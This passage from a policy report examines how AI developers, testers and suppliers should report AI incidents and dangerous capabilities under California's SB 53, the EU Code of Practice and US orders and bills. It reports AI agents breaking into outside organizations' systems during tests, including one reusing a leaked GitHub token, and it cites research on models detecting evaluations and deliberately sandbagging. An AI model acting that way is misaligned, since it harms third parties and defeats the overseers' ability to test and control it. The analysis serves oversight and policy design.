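A reasonable compromise would be to give frontier developers the broad trigger and businesses that deploy agents a narrow one. For example, a deployer might have to report only if its agent injured someone or entered another organization's systems without permission. It would not have to judge whether the agent's behavior changed anyone's view of AI risk. The deployer's rule should also cover incidents caused by planted instructions, which the federal definition of a control incident excludes. An agent that reads email from strangers gives attackers many chances to plant instructions, and its owner may never find out whether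 the agent went wrong by itself or somebody tricked it.

Requiring individual users of open models to report incidents would probably achieve little. Someone who releases a worm on purpose will not report it, so governments would have to hear about it from the victims, or from internet and cloud companies that see it spreading.

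## How can risks be reported before anything has gone wrong?

If testing shows that a model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, there is no incident to report. A government will learn of the danger only if the developer has to report what it knows about the model's abilities. The United States first tried to require this in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI.

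### The 2023 order and the quarterly rule

Biden's order used the Defense Production Act to demand information from companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that are good at, or could easily be made good at, tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical definition, the order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

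Under the order, companies had to tell the Commerce Department about current and planned training runs, who held the model weights, how they protected the training and the weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests. NIST was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on four abilities: making biological weapons easier to get, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

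The US Department of Commerce sent developers a compulsory survey in January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, a company would email the department about any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. Commerce would reply with detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. Commerce expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take them about 5,000 hours a year in total.

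The Commerce rule would have let officials ask, before a model existed, how the company would protect it. California's SB 53 does not give anyone notice that early.

However, the rule called for test results without requiring companies to run any particular test. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), a submission from the Future of Life Institute, urged Commerce to expand the quarterly reports so that they would represent red-team results more accurately. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule.

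### Internal use in California, release in Europe

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage) from internal use of their frontier models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer tells Cal OES in writing that it will follow another "reasonable schedule". The law does not define "reasonable".

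This duty covers only assessments the developer has made. A large developer can't skip them altogether, because its published safety framework must explain how it assesses the risks of internal use. But the developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The California Legislature wrote in the law's findings that reporting should be "mandatory, standardized, and objective", but the law contains no standard for the tests.

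SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also covers hacking more narrowly than weapons. Expert-level help with a biological weapon counts even if a human directs the model throughout, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or has evaded someone's control. A model that made human hackers much more dangerous would arguably fall outside the definition. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, lists the corresponding category in the EU Code of Practice as "cyber offense", with no such limit. The Code also covers harmful manipulation, which SB 53 does not.

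Under the Code, signatories give the AI Office a "model report" by the time they put a model on the EU market. The report describes the model, its test results and its safeguards. It also explains why the signatory considers the remaining risks acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. If the AI Office thinks a signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory can send a short interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. Signatories must update the report if they have reason to believe their case for the model no longer holds. Kodama and Chen note that companies that haven't signed, such as Meta, must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act, and may get more requests for information.

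California's summaries cover a developer's internal use of its models, while the EU's model reports are submitted when a model is released. If a developer used a model internally for seven months before selling it in Europe, Cal OES should receive two summaries before the AI Office received its first report on that model. Cal OES would get much less detail, though, because SB 53 requires only a summary and does not specify what it should contain.

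SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report when they release a model. In it, large developers must summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. These reports help researchers and customers, but they come too late for a government that wants to act before release.

### Federal access before release

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that calls for the US government to examine the most capable models itself, with access up to 30 days before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes this oversight as voluntary and short of formal licensing. According to CPO Magazine, an earlier draft had more compulsory elements and a window of up to 90 days, but the president dropped it in May after technology leaders lobbied against it.

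JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* explains that the order calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities and identify "covered frontier models". The think tank IAPS published reactions that criticized the order for not specifying which factors would set the threshold for coverage. One of its researchers also wanted the government to consider dangerous abilities other than hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at virology might not be covered. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order does not mention a national "reporting and disclosure standard", an idea the administration had raised about six months earlier.

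Access has one clear advantage over a report: officials can run their own tests instead of trusting the developer's. It is hard to know how much testing they do, because the administration has kept the framework secret. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, federal officials already receive a good deal of catastrophic-risk information, but outsiders can't tell which risks they examine or whether a company could safely refuse.

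### Why reports depend on testing standards

Developers can report a dangerous ability only if someone has looked for it. Suppose two developers train equally capable models. When a skilled tester runs them without safeguards, each model helps a novice complete one difficult step in growing a virus in 20% of attempts.

The careful developer removes the safeguards and makes 50 attempts. Its chance of seeing no successes is 0.8^50, or about 1 in 70,000, so it will almost certainly discover the ability. The hasty developer makes five attempts with the public version, where safeguards reduce the success rate to 2%. Its chance of seeing no successes is 0.98^5, or about 90%.

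The careful developer now has a finding to report, which may lead officials to ask for a delay and may make its customers nervous. The hasty developer can truthfully report that its tests found no such ability and release its model that week. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. California would have to argue that relying on five attempts was unreasonable, and the law does not specify how many would have been enough.

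Kolt and colleagues worried that companies would test less if they had to hand over the results. Even if no company cuts testing to avoid reporting, a reporting duty gives those that have always tested lightly an advantage over their rivals, because they will have fewer bad findings to report.

A minimum testing requirement would mostly remove this advantage. If the law required at least 50 attempts without safeguards, both developers would almost certainly find the ability and have to report it. Removing the safeguards would not be enough without the extra attempts, because with only five the hasty developer would still have about a one-in-three chance (0.8^5) of missing the ability.

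A developer that tested more than the minimum required could still find something its rival missed. The regulator would have to raise the minimum as testing methods improved, and it could run its own spot checks on models whose developers reported nothing.

The example also shows why a report has to include the uncertainty in its results. At the usual 95% confidence level, no successes in five attempts is consistent with a true success rate as high as 45%, while no successes in 50 attempts lowers that limit to about 6%. If the report included only the sentence "we found no evidence of this ability", readers couldn't tell which of these results it was based on.

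The table lists what a standard has to settle, and how far SB 53 and the EU Code settle it.

| Question | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks? | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and certain crimes without human oversight; evading control | The same weapons; cyber offense; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Which tests? | The developer decides | The developer decides, but its tests should match the state of the art |
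| How hard must testers try to draw out an ability? | No minimum | Adequate time, staff and computing power, with at least 20 business days of access recommended |
| Which version of the model, with which safeguards? | Not specified | Testers should have adequate access, which may include a version with minimal safeguards |
| Who checks? | The developer describes its use of outside evaluators | Independent outside evaluators, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" |
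| How should the developer state uncertainty? | Not specified | It should allow a safety margin, but the Code sets no size |

The two sets of rules also let developers choose their own thresholds. In September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that it would at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A rival with an equally capable model and a higher threshold might have announced nothing. Any difference a government saw between the two companies' reports would then come more from their thresholds than from their models.

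### What tests can miss

Even a demanding standard assumes that a model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) examined whether models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The human baseline was 0.92. Models have become much more capable since then, so today's are probably better at telling the two apart.

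Good behavior in a test is harder to interpret when the model recognizes the test, although recognition doesn't necessarily change how the model behaves. This is especially true for loss of control, because a model that never tries to escape when it detects monitoring gives limited evidence about what it will do when it detects none.

Tests of ability have a related problem, because a model can underperform on purpose. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) prompted models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while still doing well on harmless ones. They also trained models to hide specific abilities from anyone who didn't supply a password. A dishonest developer could in principle give a government such a model. This is a reason to let outside testers train the model themselves, since a little training on a task can reveal an ability that ordinary questions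 miss.

Tests can also overstate a model's capabilities, for example when the model cheats by stealing the answers. Testers therefore have to read what the model did as well as its score.

### Who is writing the standards

The United States has no binding standard for testing dangerous abilities. NIST published voluntary draft guidance on managing misuse risks in 2024 and a second draft in January 2025. *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry*, a commentary on the June order, argues that industry and government still have to agree on what developers should provide, including how they conduct red-team tests.

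The classified cyber benchmark might become a kind of standard. Keeping it secret stops developers from training their models to pass it, but also stops independent researchers from checking whether it measures anything useful, and makes it hard for California and the EU to adopt.

The EU has gone further, and the AI Office can now question a signatory whose testing falls short of the Code. Much still depends on how "adequate" is interpreted, a word used throughout the testing provisions. Kodama and Chen list what adequate access may include, such as the model's internal activations and its written reasoning, but only as far as security allows, so a developer could cite security to refuse almost any of it. The term's meaning will become clearer once the AI Office has accepted or rejected some model reports.

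California relies heavily on tests run by others. Ziosi and others conclude in their Carnegie guide that the state will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", the organizations and methods that can check what developers say. Until it does, Cal OES has little basis for judging the quality of the testing behind the summaries it reads.

### The cryptography findings

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported a dangerous finding to the US government although no incident had occurred. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They don't affect NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics, and the companies say the weaknesses pose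 no immediate threat to the public.

VandeHei reports that in private conversations beginning in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The public learned of this on December 2, when the NSA urged owners of national security systems to move to new encryption faster. A joint statement the same day from the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The NSA did not name the companies or the algorithms (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade*).

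None of the existing reporting duties clearly required these reports:

- Nobody was hurt and no model deceived its developer, so there was no critical safety incident under state law.
- SB 53's summaries might have left the findings out, because researchers directed the work and the law's definition covers cyberattacks that lack human oversight.
- The models were unreleased, so no EU model report was due.
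- The June framework is voluntary, and its terms are secret.

Representative Moran's bill would probably have covered the findings and given the companies seven days to report them.

The companies did report, and the warning apparently led to action. The NSA issued guidance on replacing the vulnerable encryption, and Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended. It helped that the companies had tested for this ability, and that a mathematical weakness is unusually easy to verify, since an expert can check the argument without trusting the company. Confirming that a model is good at coaching virologists takes far longer.

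The case is less encouraging about speed, because the companies say they reported "promptly" but won't publish exactly when they made the discoveries, so outsiders can't check. If the law set a deadline, the government would at least have a record of the discovery date.

The government's response could also discourage the next report. VandeHei writes that the administration asked the companies to pause this research, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA had already imposed a shutdown and proposed rules for future work. The NSA has since said that it isn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). A pause may have been justified, since officials feared that China could steal the work. But a company that expects a report to stop its research has a reason not to run the tests, like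 the hasty developer in the example above.

### Trade secrets, dangerous details and false comfort

Developers object that such reports would reveal trade secrets. A description of a training run, or a list of what a model can't yet do, would be valuable to a competitor. The rules already address much of this concern. The 2024 Commerce proposal would have kept all submissions confidential. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, as long as they explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Cal OES must also restrict the internal-use summaries to staff who need them. Governments can still leak information, and a small state office is an attractive target for spies. That is a good reason to ask companies for less detail about how they trained a model and more about what it can do.

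Some findings are dangerous to disclose. An account of how to break a widely used cipher, for example, would help an attacker as much as a defender. But developers can first report which systems are affected and how serious the problem is, and give the technical details only to the people who will fix it. In July, Anthropic judged it safe to publish *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. The December weaknesses did affect systems in use, and the companies withheld their methods.

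Too much secrecy also does harm. In the week of the announcements, rumors spread that AI was close to breaking encryption altogether. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that cryptocurrency prices plunged and an official felt the need to say that people shouldn't hoard food. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to upgrade quickly.

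Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, argues that the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk, and that NIST should speak for the government instead of the NSA. He also thinks the government's procedure for deciding whether to disclose security flaws favors secrecy. The NSA both breaks and protects codes, so it has a conflict of interest when it receives a report like this. Sending the report to NIST at the same time would reduce the risk that a weakness stays unfixed because the NSA finds it useful.

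The objection about false reassurance is the hardest to answer. Officials who receive a clean report every three months may believe the models are safe even if the tests were weak or the models detected that they were being tested. Better standards reduce this risk but can't remove it. A report should at least give the number of attempts the testers made, the version of the model they tested, and how high the true success rate could still be. It should also have an expiry date, because a clean result applies only to the model and methods that produced it. For example, a July report that AI's cryptographic discoveries affected no systems in use would have been wrong by December.

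## What makes a developer report or stay silent?

OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses in cryptography that no law clearly required it to report. But it took 29 days to tell Services Australia that an agent had broken into its Medicare portal. In both cases, OpenAI had information the recipient lacked, and its staff decided when to share it. A reporting law has to make reporting easier or increase the consequences of staying silent.

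### What each choice costs

A developer that reports an incident may show victims whom they could sue. If they sue in the US, their lawyers can ask for the report and the records behind it during discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents. Regulators may also ask for more information. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient, according to Fischer and Presta.

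Reporting also takes staff time. Complying with the October federal guidance takes "much more than an email to Washington", as Hoefer puts it. Developers are supposed to preserve evidence, reconstruct what their agents did, find the root cause and write an after-action report. Trade secrets may leak in the process, and rivals can learn from the mistake without contributing anything.

Published incidents bring bad press and become arguments for stricter laws. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models hack other companies' systems. Much of what Congress knows about such hacking comes from the companies' own disclosures. The bill she was announcing, the SAFE AI Act, would make incident reporting mandatory and add civil penalties.

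For now, the legal danger of admitting to a break-in by an AI agent may be smaller than it sounds. Under the main US hacking law, prosecutors must prove that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, and Fischer and Presta argue that no one is clearly responsible when an agent acts by itself. A victim could still try to sue for negligence. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

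Staying silent is also risky. A victim, researcher, journalist or whistleblower may reveal the incident, and the company then has to explain both what its model did and why the company hid it. It may also be fined and lose the trust of customers and officials. The same failure could happen again, but a company can often fix its own systems without telling anyone. If a rival's agents later escape through a similar gap, the harm falls on the rival and its victims, not on the company that stayed silent.

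### When a fine is too small

A company that weighs only money will report an incident when:

R < p × E

R is the company's loss from reporting, and p is the chance that somebody exposes its silence. E is how much worse off the company would be if exposed than if nobody ever found out. E normally includes most of R, because exposure also leads to lawsuits and bad press. It also includes any fine and any extra damage from having hidden the incident.

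In an example with invented figures, a large developer has an incident that California law requires it to report. Reporting would cost $5 million in legal bills, staff time and lost business. If the company stays silent, there is a 20% chance that the incident comes out anyway, and it would then pay the same $5 million plus the maximum state fine of $1 million. The expected cost of silence is therefore 20% of $6 million, or $1.2 million, which is $3.8 million less than the cost of reporting.

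The fine hardly matters here, because it raises the expected cost of silence only from $1 million to $1.2 million. Even with the fine, reporting is cheaper than silence only if the chance of exposure is above about 83%.

The table varies the figures, which are all illustrative. A safe harbor protects only companies that report, so it reduces what a company loses by reporting but not what it loses by staying silent.

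| Change | Cost of reporting | Chance of exposure | Cost if exposed | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5M | 20% | $6M | $1.2M | Silence |
| Much better detection | $5M | 90% | $6M | $5.4M | Reporting |
| $25M fine | $5M | 20% | $30M | $6M | Reporting |
| Strong safe harbor | $1M | 20% | $6M | $1.2M | Reporting |
| Moderate detection, $3M fine and partial safe harbor | $3M | 50% | $8M | $4M | Reporting |

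The moderate package works even though no single part of it would be enough. That's encouraging for lawmakers, because a 90% chance of exposure is unrealistic for an incident that shows up only in the developer's logs, and a very strong safe harbor has its own problems.

Real managers don't decide like this. They may care about the people their AI harmed, and they can only guess at p. But the calculation still helps show whether a rule encourages reporting or silence. Suppose Congress made developers liable for what their agents do, which added $10 million to the cost of any incident that became known. Reporting would cost $15 million, while the expected cost of silence would be 20% of $16 million, or $3.2 million. Liability gives a company a strong reason to prevent incidents, but unless something else changes, it also gives the company more reason to hide the ones it fails to prevent.

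### Fines that grow every day

Several bills in Congress would increase the penalty for staying silent by fining developers for each day of a violation. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a maximum of $1 million per violation per day, which IAPP's *A view from DC* contrasts with the $1 million to $3 million limits in state law. Representative Moran's bill allows $2 million a day. A "kill switch" bill described in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill following OpenAI* would also allow $2 million a day, and $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order.

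In the example above, reporting is cheaper than staying silent only if the fine exceeds $20 million, which the maximum fine at Moran's rate does on the eleventh day late. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare intrusion by August 12. If Moran's bill had been in force and covered OpenAI's model, and its seven-day limit had run from that date, the September 10 email would have been 22 days late and the maximum fine would have been $44 million.

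A daily fine is meant to encourage prompt reporting, but once the deadline has passed it discourages the company from reporting. Suppose a manager discovers that colleagues have been withholding an incident report that is already 30 days late. At $2 million a day, coming forward could cost $60 million in fines plus the original $5 million. If the company stays silent, it faces a 20% chance of paying somewhat more than that.

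A law can fix this by forgiving most of the accumulated fine when a company comes forward before anyone else exposes the incident. Moran's bill partly does this by requiring the Commerce Secretary to consider any good-faith effort to comply when setting a penalty, but a company's lawyers could not promise it a particular reduction.

Kolt and colleagues suggested a different penalty for a voluntary system. Developers would pay a deposit up front and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. The regulator would already hold the money, so it wouldn't need to sue to collect it. But the deposit would have to be large to influence a frontier developer, and a company planning to hide information could choose not to join.

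### What a safe harbor should protect

GovAI recommends piloting safe harbors to encourage candid, early reporting. A safe harbor might waive fines for a late or incomplete report, keep the report from being used in court, or protect the company from liability for the incident itself. A trial makes sense because nobody knows how much protection AI developers would need before they reported more candidly.

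Moran's bill was introduced in June and referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. It would prevent anyone from using a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, or demanding the report in discovery. The same protections would cover material the developer created "for the sole purpose" of reporting. The developer would remain liable for the incident if someone could prove the case from independent information.

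Suppose an AI agent damages a hospital's records and the hospital sues the developer. The hospital couldn't get the developer's report to Commerce, but it could still demand the agent's logs and the engineers' emails, because the developer had other reasons to create them. The hospital therefore loses little if it already knows that an AI agent was responsible and whose it was. But it may not learn this even if the developer files a report, because the bill makes reports confidential and doesn't require developers to tell victims. A separate duty to notify victims would solve most of this problem.

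The bill also deals with legal privilege, which lets a company withhold its lawyers' advice and documents prepared for litigation. Giving a privileged document to the government can end that protection, which gives a company a reason not to share its most candid analysis. Under the bill, submitting a report would not waive privilege. But engineers' ordinary emails would still be open to discovery, and a company that feared a lawsuit could tell staff to write down as little as possible.

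Other parts of the protection look too broad. Federal agencies, like states, can't use reports to regulate or punish the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty itself or to prevent risks to national security or public safety. Lawyers could argue for years over whether a particular action prevents a risk or regulates the developer.

The bar also covers criminal cases. Prosecutors needed Cruise's false crash report to make their case against the company. Read literally, Moran's bill would prevent them from using a false AI incident report the same way, because they would be enforcing a different law. Commerce could still impose a civil penalty. An exception for knowingly false reports would be simple to add.

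Protection from liability for the incident itself is the most dangerous kind. In April, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that came close to this. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) explains that the bill would protect developers from some lawsuits over "critical harms", such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A developer would have to publish safety and transparency reports and show that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly, but not that it had been careful. A company that published its reports but carelessly left a test environment connected to the internet might therefore escape a lawsuit over a resulting disaster.

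The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that liability for severe harms, without a blanket safe harbor, would give a developer's other obligations their force. That's a good argument against the Illinois approach, but a much weaker one against keeping one document out of court while the company remains liable. Aviation similarly protects pilots who report mistakes, but excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations.

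### Confidentiality and honesty

A government gives up little by keeping reports confidential, and doing so removes several of the developer's worries, including bad press, leaked secrets and rivals learning from its reports. All three state laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, and Moran's bill would do the same at the federal level. The July FRONTIER Act would restrict access to incident reports to officials who need to know. It would also exempt outside assessors' reports from the Freedom of Information Act, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*.

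Confidential reporting limits public scrutiny of incidents. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, academics, critics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors discussed it openly and identified which facts were missing. Arnold and Llerena think any further investigation will go much better as a result. If OpenAI had sent a confidential report to one office, those people could not have done this. Confidentiality also lets officials suppress a report that embarrasses them.

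A reasonable compromise would be to keep the full report confidential and publish a short account after a set period, once victims have fixed the weakness. The July FRONTIER Act instead lets state attorneys general sign up to receive reports, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). This makes it harder for one federal office to suppress a report. But the attorneys general could also sue the developer under the act, so their access makes confidentiality less reassuring to developers.

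If officials are the only readers, they also need some assurance that the report is true. The July FRONTIER Act prohibits knowingly false or misleading statements in the reports that developers publish with a new model, but not in confidential incident reports. This seems backward, because outsiders can challenge a published report. General federal law against lying to the government would partly fill the gap.

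Penalties for false statements can make honest companies say less. An engineer who suspects that a model faked its logs may leave that suspicion out of a report if being wrong could lead to a fine. The FRONTIER Act's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would help if it covered incident reports. A form with separate spaces for what the company knows and what it suspects would also help.

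### Testing the model on 2026

No law clearly required companies to report most of the incidents known from 2026, so they faced no fine for staying silent. Without a fine, a company that weighs only money will report only if exposure is nearly certain or if concealment would do extra damage. If reporting costs $5 million, that extra damage must be about $0.3 million to make reporting worthwhile when the chance of exposure is 95%, and more than $20 million when the chance is 20%.

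Some disclosures fit this well because the story was already out or about to come out. Hugging Face had already gone public, British officials held the records of Anthropic's test, and a newspaper was asking Google about Gemini.

Anthropic's decision to report the visa forms is harder to explain. There is no sign that anyone outside the company was about to trace them to its model, yet it told the State Department and published an account the next day. Seventeen days later, it filed to sell shares to the public. A company selling shares has to describe its main risks, and investors can sue if it leaves out something important, so an incident that surfaced after the listing could have been very expensive. But bad news just before a sale can also lower the share price, and Anthropic had already been publishing accounts of incidents since July.

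Government pressure may have contributed to Anthropic's decision to tell the State Department. The Commerce Department had forced the company to withdraw two models in June, so it had a strong reason to avoid surprising federal officials again. The White House demanded immediate disclosure only after that report, so its demand can't have been the cause.

Company policy only partly explains how developers handle reporting. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) compared what developers had in place as of November 2025. OpenAI described formal plans for AI safety incidents, with escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call staff. The institute found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. Google's two months of public silence are consistent with that, but OpenAI sent its warning to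 an inbox for public tips despite its formal plans.

The timing of OpenAI's email in the Medicare case proves little about its motives. OpenAI says it waited because it was investigating. It sent the email one day before outside researchers published their findings about RubyGems, when interest in its agents was about to grow, but that may be a coincidence. Until a company reports, outsiders can't tell whether it is checking its facts or hoping the problem will go away.

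Above all, we can't tell from the record how often silence works. Outsiders exposed about five of the ten known incidents. If companies successfully hid five more, an incident its developer hadn't disclosed had about a 50% chance of being exposed. If they hid 95 more, the chance was about 5%, and the public evidence is consistent with either figure.

### The company that looks

The model assumes that the developer knows about the incident. A developer that never searches its records generally can't miss a reporting deadline, and it also avoids paying for the search and having to decide whether to report what it finds.

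A developer that searches for incidents and reports them can look less safe than one that doesn't search. Suppose two developers' agents each break into ten outside systems in a year. One developer searches all its records, finds eight of the break-ins and reports them. The other doesn't search, and only one of its break-ins becomes public, because a victim detects it. The first company faces hearings, headlines and follow-up questions, while the second can tell customers that it has the better record. Arnold and Llerena likewise argue that companies that voluntarily report information face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

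Something like this may already be happening. Anthropic has the most known incidents partly because it looked for them. Press reports of possible formal EU investigations name OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both published long accounts of what went wrong. The two companies may also have had the worst incidents, but nobody can tell because the other developers have not done a comparable search.

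Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymize and combine their reports, so that governments learn about problems without punishing whoever looked for them. Anonymity works better for minor events than for a famous break-in, because there are so few frontier developers that people could guess which one was involved. It also prevents anyone from giving a company credit for being candid. Regulators could instead name the developers that found and reported their own incidents. Hoefer notes that incident records would also give insurers a better idea of which controls reduce risk. An insurer might then charge a careful developer less.

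Public credit for reporting is a weak reward if readers blame whichever developer reports the most incidents. Publishing how much each developer searched alongside its incident count would help, just as crash figures are more useful alongside miles driven. But the comparison is fair only if every developer has to search its records to the same standard. A company that reported eight incidents would then look worse than a company that reported one only if its agents had behaved worse or the other company had lied about its results.

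## What should contractors, outside testers and employees report?

In late July 2026, the security company Irregular told several AI developers that their models had reached real organizations' systems during its hacking tests. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all confirmed incidents linked to Irregular, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). While each developer knew about its own model, Irregular was better placed than any of them to see that the same fault had affected all four.

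The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similarly wide view when it tested two developers' models that month. OpenAI (2026) explains that the other developer's agent had left an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub in public, and that OpenAI's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reused it. AISI could work this out because it had run both models.

Inside a company, too, the first person to see a problem is often not a manager, as with the message board that OpenAI's on-call staff investigated in June. Victims are less reliable at noticing problems. Fortune (2026) reported that two of the three organizations whose systems Anthropic's models entered in Irregular's tests told Anthropic they had not noticed.

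### Who should have reported the Gemini break-ins?

Current law probably didn't require anyone to tell a government that Gemini had broken into three companies. The break-ins happened in May, during a test that Irregular ran. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that the test's fictional target shared its name with a real company. Irregular gave notice in late July and Google confirmed the break-ins on September 18, which may be the "nearly two months" of public silence that Fischer and Presta describe.

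California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Irregular is not a frontier developer, and the break-ins do not appear to meet the state's definition of such an incident. The EU requires reports from companies that offer a model, but Google could have relied on the disputed exemption for testing. No federal AI law applied to either company.

That leaves their contract, whose terms are not public. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, which left the two sides with different expectations. They may not have agreed on who would notify a regulator either. OpenAI said in August that it would set clearer rules for how testers should notify it of incidents.

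Irregular and Google should both have been required to report the break-ins. Irregular ran the test environment, so it could say which systems the model had reached, while Google knew more about the model. Each also had a reason to keep quiet, since the faulty environment was Irregular's and the model was Google's. A tester could send a short notice to the developer, the victims and the government once it reasonably believed that a model had entered someone else's system. The developer would then explain the model's behavior. If Irregular learned of the break-ins only in late July, a government would have heard about them under a 72-hour deadline almost seven weeks before the public did.

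Outside testers can respond to incidents quickly. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the activity within about an hour, but did not tell OpenAI until August 3. Irregular told OpenAI about a separate incident on July 29.

A tester that reports to a government on its own initiative today takes a considerable risk. Testers handle unreleased models, usually under confidentiality agreements, and they depend on developers for access and often for income. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the California law does not protect evaluation companies from retaliation, even if they are helping a government investigation. A tester could use Cal OES's reporting channel for the public, but the developer could still stop working with it or threaten to sue it for breach of contract. A reporting law could remove part of this risk by voiding any contract term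 that forbids reporting to the government.

Developers might respond to a law that makes outside testers report by using fewer of them. If every tester had the same duty, a developer could not choose one that would stay quiet, but it could do more tests itself. The EU Code of Practice limits this by asking for independent evaluation of most new models, but SB 53 does not.

### Cloud and data suppliers

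Developers rent computers from cloud companies and buy training data from firms that often employ people to write or grade it. The three state laws and Article 55 of the EU AI Act do not require these suppliers to report a customer's AI incident. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories under the EU Code tell users and businesses that build on their models how to report incidents. This practice does not extend to the developer's own suppliers.

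A cloud company may still see signs of an incident. Unusual data transfers revealed the AISI incident, and a network operator can sometimes spot such transfers without reading any files. GPT-5.6 Sol also registered accounts with outside companies that route internet traffic. Those companies had records of the new accounts but presumably didn't know that an AI agent had opened them.

Privacy is a good reason to limit what cloud companies have to report. Their contracts promise confidentiality, and the US Stored Communications Act generally bars them from voluntarily giving the government the contents of customers' files, with exceptions for emergencies such as a danger of death. A cloud company that reported a developer could also lose one of its largest customers. Some cloud companies train their own frontier models, so a developer might suspect that a rival had reported it for commercial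 reasons.

A narrow duty would avoid most of these problems. The cloud company would warn its customer as soon as it saw signs in its traffic that an agent had escaped, and would contact the government only if the customer failed to respond and the activity continued. It would report the traffic pattern and leave officials to get any files through normal legal procedures.

Data suppliers are more likely to learn about dangerous abilities than about break-ins. For example, a biologist paid by a data firm to grade a model's answers may realize before anyone senior at the developer that the model gives unusually good help with a virus. She needs somewhere to report that finding without losing her job, but California's AI law does not protect her because she does not work for the developer.

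### Companies that supply AI to government

Companies that sell to the US government already have reporting duties, but these cover only some AI incidents. A standard clause in Pentagon contracts gives suppliers 72 hours to report a cyber incident affecting systems that hold sensitive defense information. They must also preserve images of the affected systems for 90 days and pass the duty on to subcontractors.

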